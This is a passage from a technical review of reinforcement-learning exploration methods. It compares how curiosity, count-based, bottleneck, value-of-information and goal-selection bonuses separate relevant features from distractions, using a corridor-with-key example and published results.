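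The paper turns this strategy into a recommendation algorithm. It groups tags for films, music or products into broader dimensions such as genre or mood, learns which dimensions matter to a user, and searches for items within them. On three datasets, the algorithm lost less reward while learning than standard methods did. But the algorithm gets feedback after every recommendation, and the tags give it meaningful features from the start. The agent in the corridor gets no feedback until it has opened the door.

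An agent can also adjust the weighting in a bisimulation metric as it learns. Zhang and colleagues do this with the target (1 − c)·|r − r′| + c·d, where c is the adjustable weight and d is the distance between the next states. But while all rewards are zero, the target is c·d, and the distances still shrink because c is below 1, so the circularity remains.

The agent also shouldn't narrow its search too soon. Suppose the corridor has 20 lamps that switch on and off at random. When the door first opens, the agent can't tell whether any lamp's state mattered. After n successes, an average of 20 × (½)ⁿ⁻¹ lamps will have been in the same state every time, which is ten lamps after two successes and about one after five. An agent that narrowed its search after the first success could easily settle on the wrong features.

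Rewards found later may also depend on features that haven't mattered yet, so a staged bonus should keep some weight on every feature, even after many successes.

Staging can't speed up the search for the first reward. An agent that starts by counting every feature equally is using a plain visit count, with all its problems. In a task that gives only one reward, finding that reward is the whole exploration problem, so narrowing the set of features afterward comes too late to help. Staging is more useful when rewards come in a series or the agent will face similar tasks later. To speed up the first stage, the agent would need some reason other than reward to ignore the display.

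## Can controllability or compression stand in for relevance?

The agent can't affect the random number on the corridor's display, so it has a reason to ignore the display even before it finds a reward. An agent can start learning early on what its actions change, how many steps separate two states, and which parts of an observation help predict the next one. But none of these is the same as relevance. An agent that has to cross a road can't control the traffic, yet the traffic matters to its reward. A panel of lights may respond to every button the agent presses and still have no effect on its reward.

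### Features that reveal the agent's action

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) introduced the intrinsic curiosity module, or ICM. It trains a feature map φ together with an inverse-dynamics model g, like the one in LIBERTY, that guesses the agent's action:

â = g(φ(s), φ(s′))

Training brings the guess â closer to the real action a. A second network, f, predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and its error is the bonus:

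b = ½ ‖f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²

The survey *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that nothing in this training pushes the features to encode things the agent's actions don't affect. For example, the corridor's display doesn't help predict whether the agent stepped left or right.

However, nothing penalises the features for encoding the display, and they may leave out things that matter. In the corridor, the key helps to identify the action only at the two ends. At position 1 it distinguishes picking up the key from bumping into the wall, and at position 10 an agent that has the key and stays there can't have used it. Anywhere in between, a step right looks the same with or without the key. A feature map could omit the key at positions 2 to 9 without making any action harder to identify.

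*RIDE* (2020) introduced the bonus for feature change that Wang and colleagues later compared with LIBERTY and EME. Its features also come from an inverse-dynamics model. The change in these features doesn't fade as a model improves, as prediction error does, so the agent still gets a bonus late in training. In environments whose layout changes with every attempt, RIDE did significantly better than the curiosity module, random network distillation and a count bonus.

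E3B, from *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022), uses such features in a generalised count:

b = φ(s)ᵀ [Σᵢ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ + λI]⁻¹ φ(s)

The sum runs over the earlier states of the current attempt, and λ is a constant. If every state had its own feature, the bonus would be 1/(N + λ), where N is the number of visits to the state in that attempt. The E3B paper uses inverse-dynamics features, which are meant to capture only information relevant to the task, so it treats controllability as a stand-in for relevance.

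### Rewarding actions that rarely work

Some actions, such as picking up an object, do nothing in most states. In 2021, Seurin, Strub and colleagues, in *Don’t Do What Doesn’t Matter*, proposed paying the agent when such an action succeeds. Their method, DoWhaM, records how often the agent has used each action (U) and how often the state then changed (E). If the state changes, the agent earns

B = (η^(1 − E/U) − 1) / (η − 1)

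divided by the square root of the new state's visit count in the current attempt. If nothing changes, it earns nothing. The constant η controls how strongly the bonus favours rarely effective actions.

If the corridor has no display, η is 40 and "use" has worked twice in 100 tries, B is 0.93 when the agent picks up the key. A step that succeeds 95% of the time has a B of only 0.005. With the display on, the state changes almost every time, whatever the agent does, so E/U is close to 1 for all three actions and the bonus for the key nearly disappears. Seurin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest an inverse model as a remedy.

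Without such noise, DoWhaM solved all eight of the MiniGrid mazes it was tested on. When agents were trained in a key corridor without any task reward, the DoWhaM agent got through the locked door and picked up the ball behind it in 7% of attempts, while agents with RIDE, random network distillation or a count bonus did so in less than 0.6%. The other agents also tried to pick things up, but usually with nothing in front of them.

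An action that rarely works can still be irrelevant. Seurin and colleagues tested this by filling rooms with objects the agent could handle but didn't need. Every method got worse as they added objects, but only DoWhaM still reached the exit consistently in the fullest rooms.

### Counting through the states that follow

The successor representation Ψ(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ for an agent starting in s. It is the special case of successor features in which every state has its own feature. Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2020), in *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation*, used it to count visits indirectly. For any state s, the entries Ψ(s, s′) add up to 1/(1 − γ), because the agent is always in exactly one state. If the agent's estimates start at zero, their sum rises toward this value with each visit to s. The exploration bonus is β divided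 by the current sum.

Machado and colleagues tested the bonus on RiverSwim, a chain of six states with a small reward that is easy to reach and a much larger one that is hard to reach. Over 5,000 steps, a standard agent collected about 25,000 points, and the same agent with the bonus collected about 1.2 million.

They also proved a link to visit counts for a variant Ψ̃ that adds one imaginary transition out of each state. If n is the number of visits to s, and ‖Ψ̃(s)‖ is the sum of its entries, then

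γ/(n + 1) − γ²/(1 − γ) ≤ (1 + γ) − ‖Ψ̃(s)‖ ≤ γ/(n + 1)

The lower limit is loose. With γ = 0.95, the two limits are 18 apart, while the visit count changes either one by less than 1. The measurements are more convincing, since the total grew with the number of visits in RiverSwim.

This bonus doesn't favour relevant differences when every state has its own entry. All 1,000 states of the corridor approach the same total, so a new number on the display is as novel as the key. For Atari games, Machado and colleagues used successor features and also trained the network to predict the next screen. The prediction task gave the network something to learn before the first reward, but it also led the network to encode whatever is predictable on the screen, relevant or not. The agent averaged 1,395 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 100 without the screen prediction and 399 with the prediction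 but no bonus.

### Distance in steps

ETD, which Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, introduced, treats two states as similar if the agent can get from one to the other quickly. Let p(y|x) be the discounted share of time that an agent starting in x will spend in y. The distance is

d(x, y) = ln[p(y|y) / p(y|x)]

If the agent always takes k steps to get from x to y, then p(y|x) is γᵏ times p(y|y), so the distance is k·ln(1/γ). The bonus for a new state is its distance from the nearest earlier state in the same attempt, so returning to a state gives no bonus.

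A network learns the distance by training on batches of states, each paired with a state from later in the same attempt, and learning which belong together. Noise that changes at every step doesn't help match them, so training doesn't push the network to encode it.

Jiang and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to every observation in MiniGrid. NovelD, which gives a bonus only for the first visit to a state in each attempt, had been the strongest alternative to ETD without noise. With noise, it failed completely because every state looked new. E3B still performed reasonably well, and ETD did best. Part of ETD's advantage came from its distance measure. When they kept ETD's bonus but measured distance in inverse-dynamics features, performance was about the same in a maze with one key and one door, but worse in a more complicated maze.

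This noise was independent from one step to the next, which makes it easy to filter out. A display that showed a long fixed sequence of numbers would be harder to filter out, because the numbers help match earlier and later states. Each new number would be one step away from the last, so an agent that stood watching the display could earn as much reward as one that walked into an unexplored passage.

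### What a bottleneck throws away

Inverse-dynamics training gives a network no reason to keep the display, whereas an information bottleneck gives it a reason to discard it. The method turns an observation X into a compressed code Z that should help to predict some target Y. Training minimises

β·I(X; Z) − I(Z; Y)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The first term is the price of storing information about the observation, and the second is the benefit for prediction.

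If each variable's values are equally likely, the position in the corridor takes 3.3 bits to store, the key 1 bit and the display 5.6 bits. When the target is the next state, the display's current number doesn't help predict the next one, so storing it adds a penalty of 5.6β with no benefit. The best code leaves it out, however small β is. If the display followed a fixed sequence, the current number would determine the next one, and the best code would keep it when β is small.

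The choice of target therefore determines what counts as noise. The table shows what information is useful for a network to keep under different targets, assuming that the panel's lights stay on until the agent switches them off and that there is little penalty for storing information.

| Target | Random display | Traffic on a road to be crossed | Lights the agent can switch, with no effect on reward |
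|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's action | Drop | Keep only where it changes an action's result | Keep |
| The next or previous state | Drop | Keep | Keep |
| Value, before any reward | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| Value, after many rewards | Drop | Keep | Drop |

Only the last row matches relevance in all three cases, and it requires rewards.

A policy can use information that the bonus ignores, so dropping the traffic from the bonus need not do much harm. The chicken in Freeway needs to see the cars, but it doesn't need a reward for every new arrangement of them. Such rewards stopped Martin and colleagues' agent from crossing. The loss matters when the agent has to seek out something it can't control. If the only way across a river is a ferry that comes once an hour whatever the agent does, a bonus for controllable changes gives the agent no reason to wait for it.

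### Noise that responds to the agent

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Drop-Bottleneck*, tested the opposite case, in which the agent can control something irrelevant. Their method learns a probability pᵢ of dropping each feature Xᵢ. The storage cost is

Σᵢ H(Xᵢ)·(1 − pᵢ)

where H(Xᵢ) is the feature's entropy, the number of bits it takes to record. The features that remain have to help to recognise which states come directly before and after one another. A new state earns a large bonus if it seems unlikely to be a neighbour of the states the agent has already seen in the attempt.

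The tests used a three-dimensional maze from VizDoom, a research platform based on the game Doom. Noise or pictures replaced part of the image. The table gives the average reward over ten runs when the agent started furthest from the goal. The third column shows the results when a standard bottleneck, which blurs features instead of dropping them, replaced Drop-Bottleneck.

| Distraction | Curiosity module | Standard bottleneck | Drop-Bottleneck |
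|---|---|---|---|
| Noise independent of the agent | 0.73 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Noise triggered by actions | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Pictures triggered by actions | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

The curiosity module coped fairly well with noise the agent couldn't influence but failed when the agent's actions changed the noise, as the first row of the previous table suggests. In a second set of mazes, with a new layout for every attempt, an agent using the module scored lower than one with no bonus under all six combinations of distraction and reward. Drop-Bottleneck scored highest of the methods tested in all six.

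Drop-Bottleneck can ignore a freshly drawn random picture because the picture carries no information about the previous state. Lights that stay on would be harder to ignore, since they help to recognise neighbouring states. The two bottlenecks had the same target, so the large gap between them shows that other things matter besides the target.

### Compressing towards the next state

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Bottleneck for Robust Self-Supervised Exploration*, compress the current state and action into a code that predicts the next state. Their bonus measures how far this code departs from a standard bell curve. For tasks with few enough states to list, they show that the ideal version of the bonus is approximately proportional to 1/√(N + λ), where N is the number of visits to the state and action and λ is a constant. The bonus therefore shrinks with repeated visits, as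 a count-based bonus does.

This target doesn't need a reward, but the codes can collapse to a single point, as they can with a bisimulation metric. Bai and colleagues prevent this by using a slowly updated copy of the encoder and by training the model to distinguish the real next state from randomly chosen ones.

Boxes of random noise on Atari screens barely affected the method in Alien and Time Pilot. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, both the method and the curiosity module failed. Bai and colleagues suggest that the boxes covered the ball. If so, no choice of target could have restored the hidden information.

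In *Novelty Search in Representational Space for Sample Efficient Exploration*, Tao, François-Lavet and Pineau (2020) also compress states to the information needed to predict transitions, and they measure novelty as the average distance to the nearest past states. In a maze with a key, three learned numbers were enough to separate states with the key from states without it and to keep nearby positions close together. The agent reached the goal in an average of 525 steps, compared with 659 for an agent with a count bonus. With only five trials each, that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.23).

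Tao and colleagues also set part of the compression themselves, by choosing the smallest number of features that could represent each environment's dynamics as they understood them. In a four-room maze, a compact code sometimes generalised too far and represented the openings between rooms as wall, so the agent depended on random actions to get through.

Luo and colleagues found in 2025 that self-prediction filters out noise better than a behavioural metric alone. This also supports predicting what comes next. But the noise in their tests changed independently of the agent, so the result doesn't cover the button-operated panel.

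### Compressing towards value

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2019), in *Curiosity-Bottleneck*, use value as the target. A network turns each observation into a bell curve for each of several numbers, with mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ. A second network has to estimate value from a random draw from those curves. The bonus is the divergence of the curves from a standard one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

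b = ½ Σₖ (μₖ² + σₖ² − ln σₖ² − 1)

This is roughly the length of the observation's code. Common observations get short codes, and information that doesn't help predict value makes a code longer without benefit. A long code should therefore mean that an observation is both rare and relevant.

Before the first reward, all the value targets are zero, so only the pressure to compress remains. It shortens the codes of frequent observations first, which leaves a larger bonus for unfamiliar ones. Kim and colleagues describe this as a first phase in which the agent explores without regard to the task and so explores distractions too. In the corridor, a new number on the display could earn as large a bonus as the key during this phase. The bonus would fade if the network learned to give every observation the standard curve.

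The first noise test of Curiosity-Bottleneck used images of clothing, some with boxes of random noise. A higher score meant that a novelty measure responded more to a rare type of clothing relative to rare noise. Curiosity-Bottleneck scored 4.97 and random network distillation scored 1.44. Without the compression term, Curiosity-Bottleneck's score fell to 0.39. But its network learned from a correct label for every training image, which is far more guidance than a sparse reward provides.

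A second test did use rewards, which the agent earned by finding hidden items in a grid. Noise appeared whenever it stood still for too long or, in another version, went near a corner. Kim and colleagues found that their agent learned to ignore the noise and clearly outperformed the others, which often stopped moving or stayed near the corners. Each item the agent found led to another, so it had a steady supply of rewards from which to learn what mattered. The method also did best on three Atari games with noise boxes, including Montezuma's Revenge, though with only two runs per game.

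Bai and colleagues later tested Curiosity-Bottleneck with the reward set to zero throughout, so it had nothing to predict. They compared it with their own method and two others on 18 Atari games, using the game score only for evaluation. Their method, which compresses its input while keeping information about the next state, did best on 15 of them.

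## Can value estimates direct the search for new states?

An agent can use a measure of novelty that ignores relevance, then use value estimates to decide which unfamiliar states to visit. Decision theory offers a standard for this choice. The value of a discovery is how much it improves the agent's later choices, so a discovery that changes none of them has no value.

### What a discovery is worth

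Suppose an agent has one option that it knows is worth 0.5. It has never tried option A, whose value could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, or option B, whose value lies between 0 and 0.2. If the agent learned that A's value x is below 0.5, it would stay with the known option and gain nothing. If x is above 0.5, it would switch and gain x − 0.5. The expected gain is the value of information:

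∫ (x − 0.5) dx, from 0.5 to 1, = 0.125

The value of information is zero for B because B can't beat the known option. A count bonus is the same for both untried options, since the agent has tried neither.

Dearden, Friedman and Russell used this calculation to choose actions in *Bayesian Q-learning* (1998). Their agent keeps a probability distribution over the value of each action and picks the action with the highest sum of expected value and value of information. Option A scores 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, the known option scores 0.5 and option B scores 0.1, so the agent tries A. This rule did better than every other exploration strategy they tested.

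One of the alternatives was a form of Thompson sampling, the strategy that Nabati and colleagues later used with learned features. It chooses each action with the estimated probability that the action is the best, regardless of how much better it might be. Suppose the known action is worth 0.5, and an untried action has a 40% chance of being worth 0.51 and is otherwise worthless. Thompson sampling chooses the untried action 40% of the time. It does the same if the action's possible value is 0.9 instead of 0.51, although the value of information rises from 0.004 to 0.16.

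### Why agents need approximations

To explore perfectly, an agent would have to consider every sequence of actions, the observations and rewards that could follow, and how each would change its beliefs and later choices. In the corridor without its display, an agent that knows nothing about the effects of its three actions must allow for 20 possible next states after each one. That makes 60 possibilities per step and about 5 × 10²⁶ histories over the 15 steps of the shortest solution. Mehta, Char and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory*, describe the exact calculation as requiring a lot of computation even in small tasks and totally intractable in continuous ones.

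Dearden and colleagues used a rule that looks only one discovery ahead. *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999) extended it to agents that learn a model of their environment. The agent samples models that fit its experience, solves each one, and averages the gains from learning an action's true value.

Looking one step ahead can miss discoveries that are useful only in combination. Suppose a known option is worth 0.5, and an uncertain option is worth 1 if two independent conditions both hold and 0 otherwise. Each condition has a probability of ½. If the agent checks one condition and finds that it holds, the uncertain option is worth 0.5 on average, which is no better than the known option, so the one-step value of information is zero. Checking both conditions is worth ¼ × 0.5 = 0.125. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) names looking only one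 step ahead as the method's main limitation, and *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* improves on the rule by simulating further ahead.

Other approximations replace the value of information with uncertainty about value. EME, for example, uses disagreement among reward models. Uncertainty is easier to estimate, but it can be high for an option that has no chance of being chosen.

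### Information about the best trajectory

Mehta and colleagues chose a different target. Their agent looks for observations that would tell it most about the optimal trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that an agent with full knowledge would follow. It samples 15 models of the environment that fit its data and plans the best trajectory in each. It then considers a possible exploratory route and calculates

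H(next states) − average of H(next states, given one of the planned trajectories)

where H is entropy. The difference is large if knowing the best trajectory would help to predict what the agent will see on the route. Since mutual information is symmetric, observing the route must then say equally much about the best trajectory.

The table shows the median number of steps of experience, over five runs, that each agent needed to match a planner with access to the true environment. The three agents used the same model and planning algorithm and differed only in what they sought. The plasma tasks use simulators trained on data from the DIII-D fusion reactor.

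| Task | Information about the best trajectory | Information about the environment | Immediate progress on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 21 | 36 | 46 |
| Pole on a cart | 131 | 161 | 201 |
| Plasma pressure | 46 | 276 | 76 |
| Plasma pressure and rotation | 201 | over 500 | over 500 |
| Robot arm | 251 | over 1,000 | 751 |

The first agent's model was the most accurate at the points the agent needed for acting, but not at points drawn from the whole state space. The agent needed less experience because it did not learn the other regions well.

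This is good evidence that a task can direct exploration, but Mehta and colleagues gave the agent the reward function, so it had to learn only how the environment responds to its actions. The corridor's agent, by contrast, doesn't know that opening the door earns a reward. Planning was also slow, taking between 22 seconds and seven minutes per round. A trajectory consists of complete states, so the method filters out irrelevant places better than irrelevant features. For example, if the corridor's display ran through an unknown fixed sequence, learning that sequence would count as information about the best trajectory.

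### Spreading visits among states of similar value

Some methods give an agent a bonus for visiting states as evenly as possible (maximising state entropy). This can backfire once the agent has found a reward. The agent returns to valuable states to collect the reward, so those states become familiar and the bonus favours the rest of the environment. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Value-Conditional State Entropy Exploration* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) reports this in a maze with a narrow gap. The agent reached the goal several times early on, but after 100,000 steps it was still exploring the wide area in front of the gap.

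Their remedy is to compare each state only with states of similar estimated value. The bonus is

b(s) = ψ(n + 1)/m + ln ε, with ε = 2 · max(‖s − sₖ‖, |v − vₖ|)

Here v is the state's estimated value, sₖ and vₖ are the state and value of its k-th nearest neighbour in a batch of remembered states, and n is the number of states in the batch that are closer in value than that neighbour. The distance between two states is the larger of their differences in state and in value. The state has m dimensions, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm.

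Suppose k = 1 and a state just beyond the gap is 0.1 away from a familiar state on the near side. The familiar state's value is 2 lower, and the nearest visited state of equal value is 1 away. Plain state entropy uses the distance of 0.1, so the state beyond the gap looks familiar. When the distance also includes value, the near-side state is 2 away, so the equal-value state becomes the nearest neighbour and ε is ten times as large.

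In a maze with a gap in a stream of lava, the method had an average success rate of 88.8%, compared with 13.9% for plain state entropy. Changing the size of the plain entropy bonus didn't solve the problem, because a large bonus outweighed the reward and a small one slowed exploration. On a robot task that required opening a door, the method reached a success rate of 85% after 100,000 steps, while the same learning algorithm without a bonus stayed at zero.

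However, the maximum in the formula can only lengthen distances, so two states that differ in nuisance variation stay as far apart as before, even if their values are equal. The method therefore protects exploration around valuable states but does not filter out the corridor's display. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the method works exactly like plain state entropy until the agent receives its first reward.

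### Seeking errors in predicted reward

Simmons-Edler, Eisner and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Prediction Error as an Exploration Objective in Deep RL*, rewarded an agent for finding places where its value estimates are wrong. Their method, QXplore, trains one network to estimate action values from the task's reward. A second network learns a separate exploration policy whose reward is the size of the first network's prediction error:

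b = |Q(s, a) − (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))|

The maximum is over the next action a′. Both networks learn from the shared experience, so the first can exploit rewards that the second has found.

In the opening example, suppose the agent starts with the average value as its estimate for each untried option. Its expected error is 0.25 for option A and 0.05 for option B. Prediction error therefore favours A, as the value of information does, but it still rewards trying B. Prediction error also has a version of the noisy-TV problem, because a slot machine that pays 0 or 1 at random produces an error of about 0.5 on every pull, even after the agent has learned its average payoff.

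Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared QXplore with random network distillation on simulated robots, with five runs per task. When a cheetah had to run a certain distance to earn any reward, the two methods performed about equally. In another version, the cheetah received 0 near the start, −1 per step further out, and 100 per step beyond a distant threshold. QXplore did much better in this version because the unexpected penalties drew the cheetah outwards. It also did better on three tasks in which a robot arm had to move an object to a changing target. When the researchers kept both of QXplore's policies but replaced its bonus with one from random network distillation, the cheetah found the reward too rarely to learn the task.

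Before the first reward, a perfect value network would output zero everywhere, and QXplore's bonus would vanish. The method therefore depends on the network generalising imperfectly. A network trained to output zero on familiar states usually gives nonzero outputs on unfamiliar ones, so QXplore initially relies on a form of state novelty. Late in training, the exploration policy ran up to the reward threshold and stopped, or jumped back and forth across it, because value was hardest to predict there.

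### Averaging rewards over nearby states

A simpler scheme groups similar states and gives a bonus to groups that are rarely visited or rich in reward. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Clustered Reinforcement Learning*, divide each new batch of experience into clusters and calculate

b(s) = η/N + (1 − η)·R/N

where N is the number of states in the cluster, R is the sum of their rewards, and η sets the balance between novelty and quality. Suppose η is 0.1. A cluster with 100 states and a total reward of 10 has a bonus of 0.091, while one with five states and no reward has a bonus of 0.02. The agent goes back to the familiar cluster.

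The average reward R/N doesn't shrink as the agent becomes familiar with a cluster, so the second term spreads rewards to neighbouring states more than it measures novelty. It also uses immediate reward instead of value, so the corridor's key would gain only from the first term unless it was in the same cluster as the door.

The 2019 version of *Clustered Reinforcement Learning*, by Ma, Zhao and Li, gave no bonus until a batch contained a reward. Its results on the Atari game Venture depended on how heavily the bonus weighted novelty. With the overall size of the bonus fixed, the score was 292 without a novelty term, 524 with a small one and 182 with a large one. On Frostbite, the method scored 4,559 against 2,954 for a count-based bonus with the same learning algorithm, but on Gravitar it scored slightly lower than the count-based bonus. The Frostbite score also varied irregularly with the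 number of clusters, from about 6,275 with 8 clusters to 2,249 with 12, 4,527 with 16 and 1,346 with 20. For the 2025 version, Ma and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each Atari game, which makes it harder to predict how well the method would do on a new task.

### Choosing intermediate goals

*DISCOVER* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) directs exploration by choosing goals for an agent that takes a goal as an input and learns to reach many different ones. The designer specifies a single target G, such as a location in a maze. In each attempt the agent chooses an intermediate goal g from the states it has already reached, goes there, and then acts at random until time runs out. It learns from the whole attempt, replacing the goal in most of the training data with a state it reached later.

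The reward is −1 for every step until the agent reaches its goal. Apart from discounting, V(s, g) is therefore minus the expected number of steps from s to g. DISCOVER trains six networks, called critics, to estimate this value. It uses their average as V and their standard deviation as the uncertainty σ. The agent picks the goal with the highest score:

score(g) = α[V(s₀, g) + βσ(s₀, g)] + (1 − α)[V(g, G) + βσ(g, G)]

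where s₀ is the starting state. The term V(s₀, g) measures achievability, since it is high for goals the agent can reach quickly. The uncertainty σ(s₀, g) measures novelty, since the critics disagree about places the agent has seldom reached. The second bracket measures relevance, which is high if the target is close to g or if it might be.

In their experiments, Diaz-Bone and colleagues set β to 1 and used σ(s₀, g) in both brackets. The score then reduces to

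αV(s₀, g) + (1 − α)V(g, G) + σ(s₀, g)

Suppose α is 0.15 and the agent has three candidates:

| Candidate goal | V(s₀, g) | σ(s₀, g) | V(g, G) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the start | −5 | 0.5 | −90 | −76.8 |
| Edge of the known area, towards the target | −40 | 8 | −60 | −49 |
| Edge of the known area, away from the target | −40 | 8 | −120 | −100 |

The agent goes to the edge nearest the target. Without V(g, G), the two edge goals would have the same score.

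The weight α adapts during training to keep the agent's success rate at its chosen goals near 50%. It rises when the agent fails too often, which favours easier goals, and falls when the agent succeeds too often. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign from this description, probably by mistake.)

### Why a direction helps

An undirected search has to cover the whole space. If each dimension of a maze has ten cells, a two-dimensional maze has 100 cells and a six-dimensional one has a million. A search guided in the right direction can stay near a single path.

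Diaz-Bone and colleagues turned this into a bound on the number of attempts before the target comes within reach. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the effect of α, it grows as

D·d²/κ³

where D is the distance from the start to the target, d is the number of features needed to represent value, and κ says how far beyond its past goals the agent can reliably go. The proof considers a goal that is ε steps further along the best path to the target. This goal is ε closer to the target and at most ε further from the start, so its score, leaving out uncertainty, is higher by at least

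(1 − α)ε − αε = (1 − 2α)ε

If α is below ½, a better goal always lies further along the path. The agent needs a number of attempts proportional to d²/κ² to find a nearly best goal among those within reach, and it must advance about D/κ times.

The size of the maze doesn't appear directly in the bound, but it can affect the bound through d, which equals the number of states if every state has its own feature. The bound assumes that value is a weighted sum of known features and that every attempt gives the agent evidence about the distance from its chosen goal to the target.

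### Results and ablations

The experiments covered a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, a robot arm moving a cube, and a point moving through mazes of two to six dimensions, with ten runs for each method. DISCOVER learned faster than all four alternative ways of choosing goals. One of these used the same achievability and novelty terms without relevance, so comparing DISCOVER with it isolates the benefit of relevance fairly well.

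The gap was widest in the high-dimensional mazes. The undirected methods eventually succeeded in two dimensions but failed in every maze with more than three. DISCOVER reached a 10% success rate within 50 million steps in mazes with up to six dimensions. Agents that used curiosity or similar bonuses without intermediate goals never solved even the simpler versions of the robot tasks.

Fixing α gave worse results than any of the adaptive versions. At 0.5 the agent chose goals that were too easy, and at 0 it chose goals that were too hard. No weight on σ(g, G), the uncertainty about the target's distance, clearly improved performance, so Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced that term.

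Like Mehta and colleagues' agent, DISCOVER starts with a definition of success. The target is in the same space as the agent's other goals, so the critics can learn about distance from practice at reaching nearby places before the agent has ever reached the target. This avoids the circularity that affects reward-based distances, but only for tasks whose solution a designer can describe as a state to reach.

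### When early value estimates are wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that early value estimates are unreliable and may steer an agent away from the solution. How serious this is depends on the kind of error.

Value estimates that are the same everywhere do little harm, because the agent then chooses which states to seek based on their novelty. DISCOVER's critics at first rated every known state as far from the target, and their estimates differed clearly between states only as the agent got closer. Small errors in learned estimates also seem tolerable. In Kim and colleagues' maze experiments, the agent given values computed with the simulator did best, but the agent with learned values came close and clearly outperformed the one using plain state entropy.

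Directed search can work even when its estimates of relevance contain random errors. Diaz-Bone and colleagues measured relevance by straight-line distance to the target and added noise to the target's location before the agent chose each goal. Even with substantial noise, the agent solved mazes that undirected methods could not. The errors partly cancel out because they point in a different direction each time.

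A consistent error is more dangerous, and optimism protects against it only if the agent accounts for its uncertainty. If the agent underrates an option and adds too small a bonus for uncertainty, it never collects the data that would correct the estimate, as in Kolter and Ng's example of the unlucky slot machine.

Overestimates usually correct themselves, because the agent visits the overrated state and learns that it is worth less. In DISCOVER, this correction can fail. Suppose the corridor's agent has the open door as its target and has already picked up the key once by chance. Position 1 with the key is 5 steps from the start and 10 from the target, so with α at 0.15 it scores −9.25 before uncertainty. Position 9 without the key is 19 steps from the target and should score −16.75. But if the critics' estimates depend only on position and put it 2 steps from the target, it scores −2.3,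 and the agent keeps walking to the locked door. Because the agent always reaches position 9, α falls, which puts more weight on the mistaken estimate.

Arriving at position 9 doesn't correct the error either. The critics train on goals the agent has pursued or reached, and the open door is not yet one of them, so their estimates of its distance have to generalise from other goals. Diaz-Bone and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that can't generalise in this way may never reach the target. Disagreement among the critics would reveal the error only if their estimates didn't all share it. One remedy would be for the agent to sometimes pursue the target from position 9, because training on its failed attempts would raise the critics' estimates of the distance to the door.

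## Can pretrained models or people supply the relevant features?

An agent that has never opened the corridor's door can't learn from its rewards that the key matters. People already know that keys open doors, and models trained on human writing and captioned pictures contain some of the same knowledge. Both can supply features before the agent receives its first reward, but these features reflect what usually matters to people, which may differ from what matters in a particular task.

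### Grouping scenes by how people describe them

In *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022) point out that a person would describe a screen of static as a TV with no signal, whatever the pattern. A novelty measure based on such descriptions would treat all the patterns as one state.

Researchers rewarded an agent in a simulated house and a simulated city for reaching states far from those it had already seen in the same attempt. They changed only the features used to measure that distance, replacing the standard ones from an inverse-dynamics model with ones from pretrained image encoders such as CLIP's, which had learned to match pictures with captions. In the house, the pretrained features improved sample efficiency by 50% to 70% when the agent had to lift or place an object, and by 18% to 38% when it had to find a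 toy among many other things. In the city, where there was no task reward, the agent covered about twice the area with the pretrained features.

Another experiment tested whether the meaning of the captions matters. A program used the simulator's data to caption each scene, and the agent earned a bonus when a network failed to predict the caption. In a control, Tam and colleagues mismatched scenes and captions but kept each caption about as common as before. The control agent did worse and failed at placing and finding objects.

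*Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) seems to contradict this result. It hid the meaning of the messages in a grid world by replacing each one with an arbitrary number, and the agents still did nearly as well. Both results make sense if the benefit comes mainly from which states share a description, because numbering the messages keeps those groups intact, while mismatched captions group unrelated scenes together.

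CLIP's features can help even in worlds that look nothing like photographs. Gupta, Karkus and colleagues replaced RIDE's learned features with CLIP's in *Foundation Models for Semantic Novelty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), so the agent earned a bonus for the change in CLIP's output from one step to the next. In a MiniGrid key corridor, this agent had an average return of 0.9, compared with 0.0 for RIDE. But RIDE had to learn its features from images here, whereas its original experiments used a compact code that listed the objects. RIDE did well in Wang and colleagues' key corridor, so much of CLIP's advantage may be that the agent doesn't have to learn visual features. CLIP could tell the shapes and colours apart, but it didn't identify a square as a door.

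*Imagine, Verify, Execute* (Lee, Ekpo and colleagues, 2025) introduced IVE, a more recent robot system that uses explicit descriptions. The vision-language model GPT-4o turns each camera image into a scene graph, a list of objects and relations such as "blue block, stacked on, tray". The system stores past graphs, proposes an arrangement that differs from them, checks whether it is physically plausible, and carries it out with ready-made skills.

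The states IVE visited had 4.1 to 7.8 times the entropy of those visited by agents with standard novelty bonuses. The ready-made skills don't fully explain this, because choosing among them at random produced less than half as many distinct scene graphs. Lee and colleagues also trained policies to imitate the collected data and gave them new arrangements to reproduce. With five objects, the success rate was 58% for policies trained on IVE's data, 50% for human data and 8% for data from random network distillation. These rates match 7, 6 and 1 successes out of 12, so the test may have included as few as 12 trials.

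### Letting people propose goals and the agent prune them

People can also list things that might be worth achieving, even if they don't know how to solve the task. *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* (Bagaria and Schaul, 2023) calls these proto-goals. Each is a yes-or-no condition, such as "the agent is at position 4" or "the agent holds the key".

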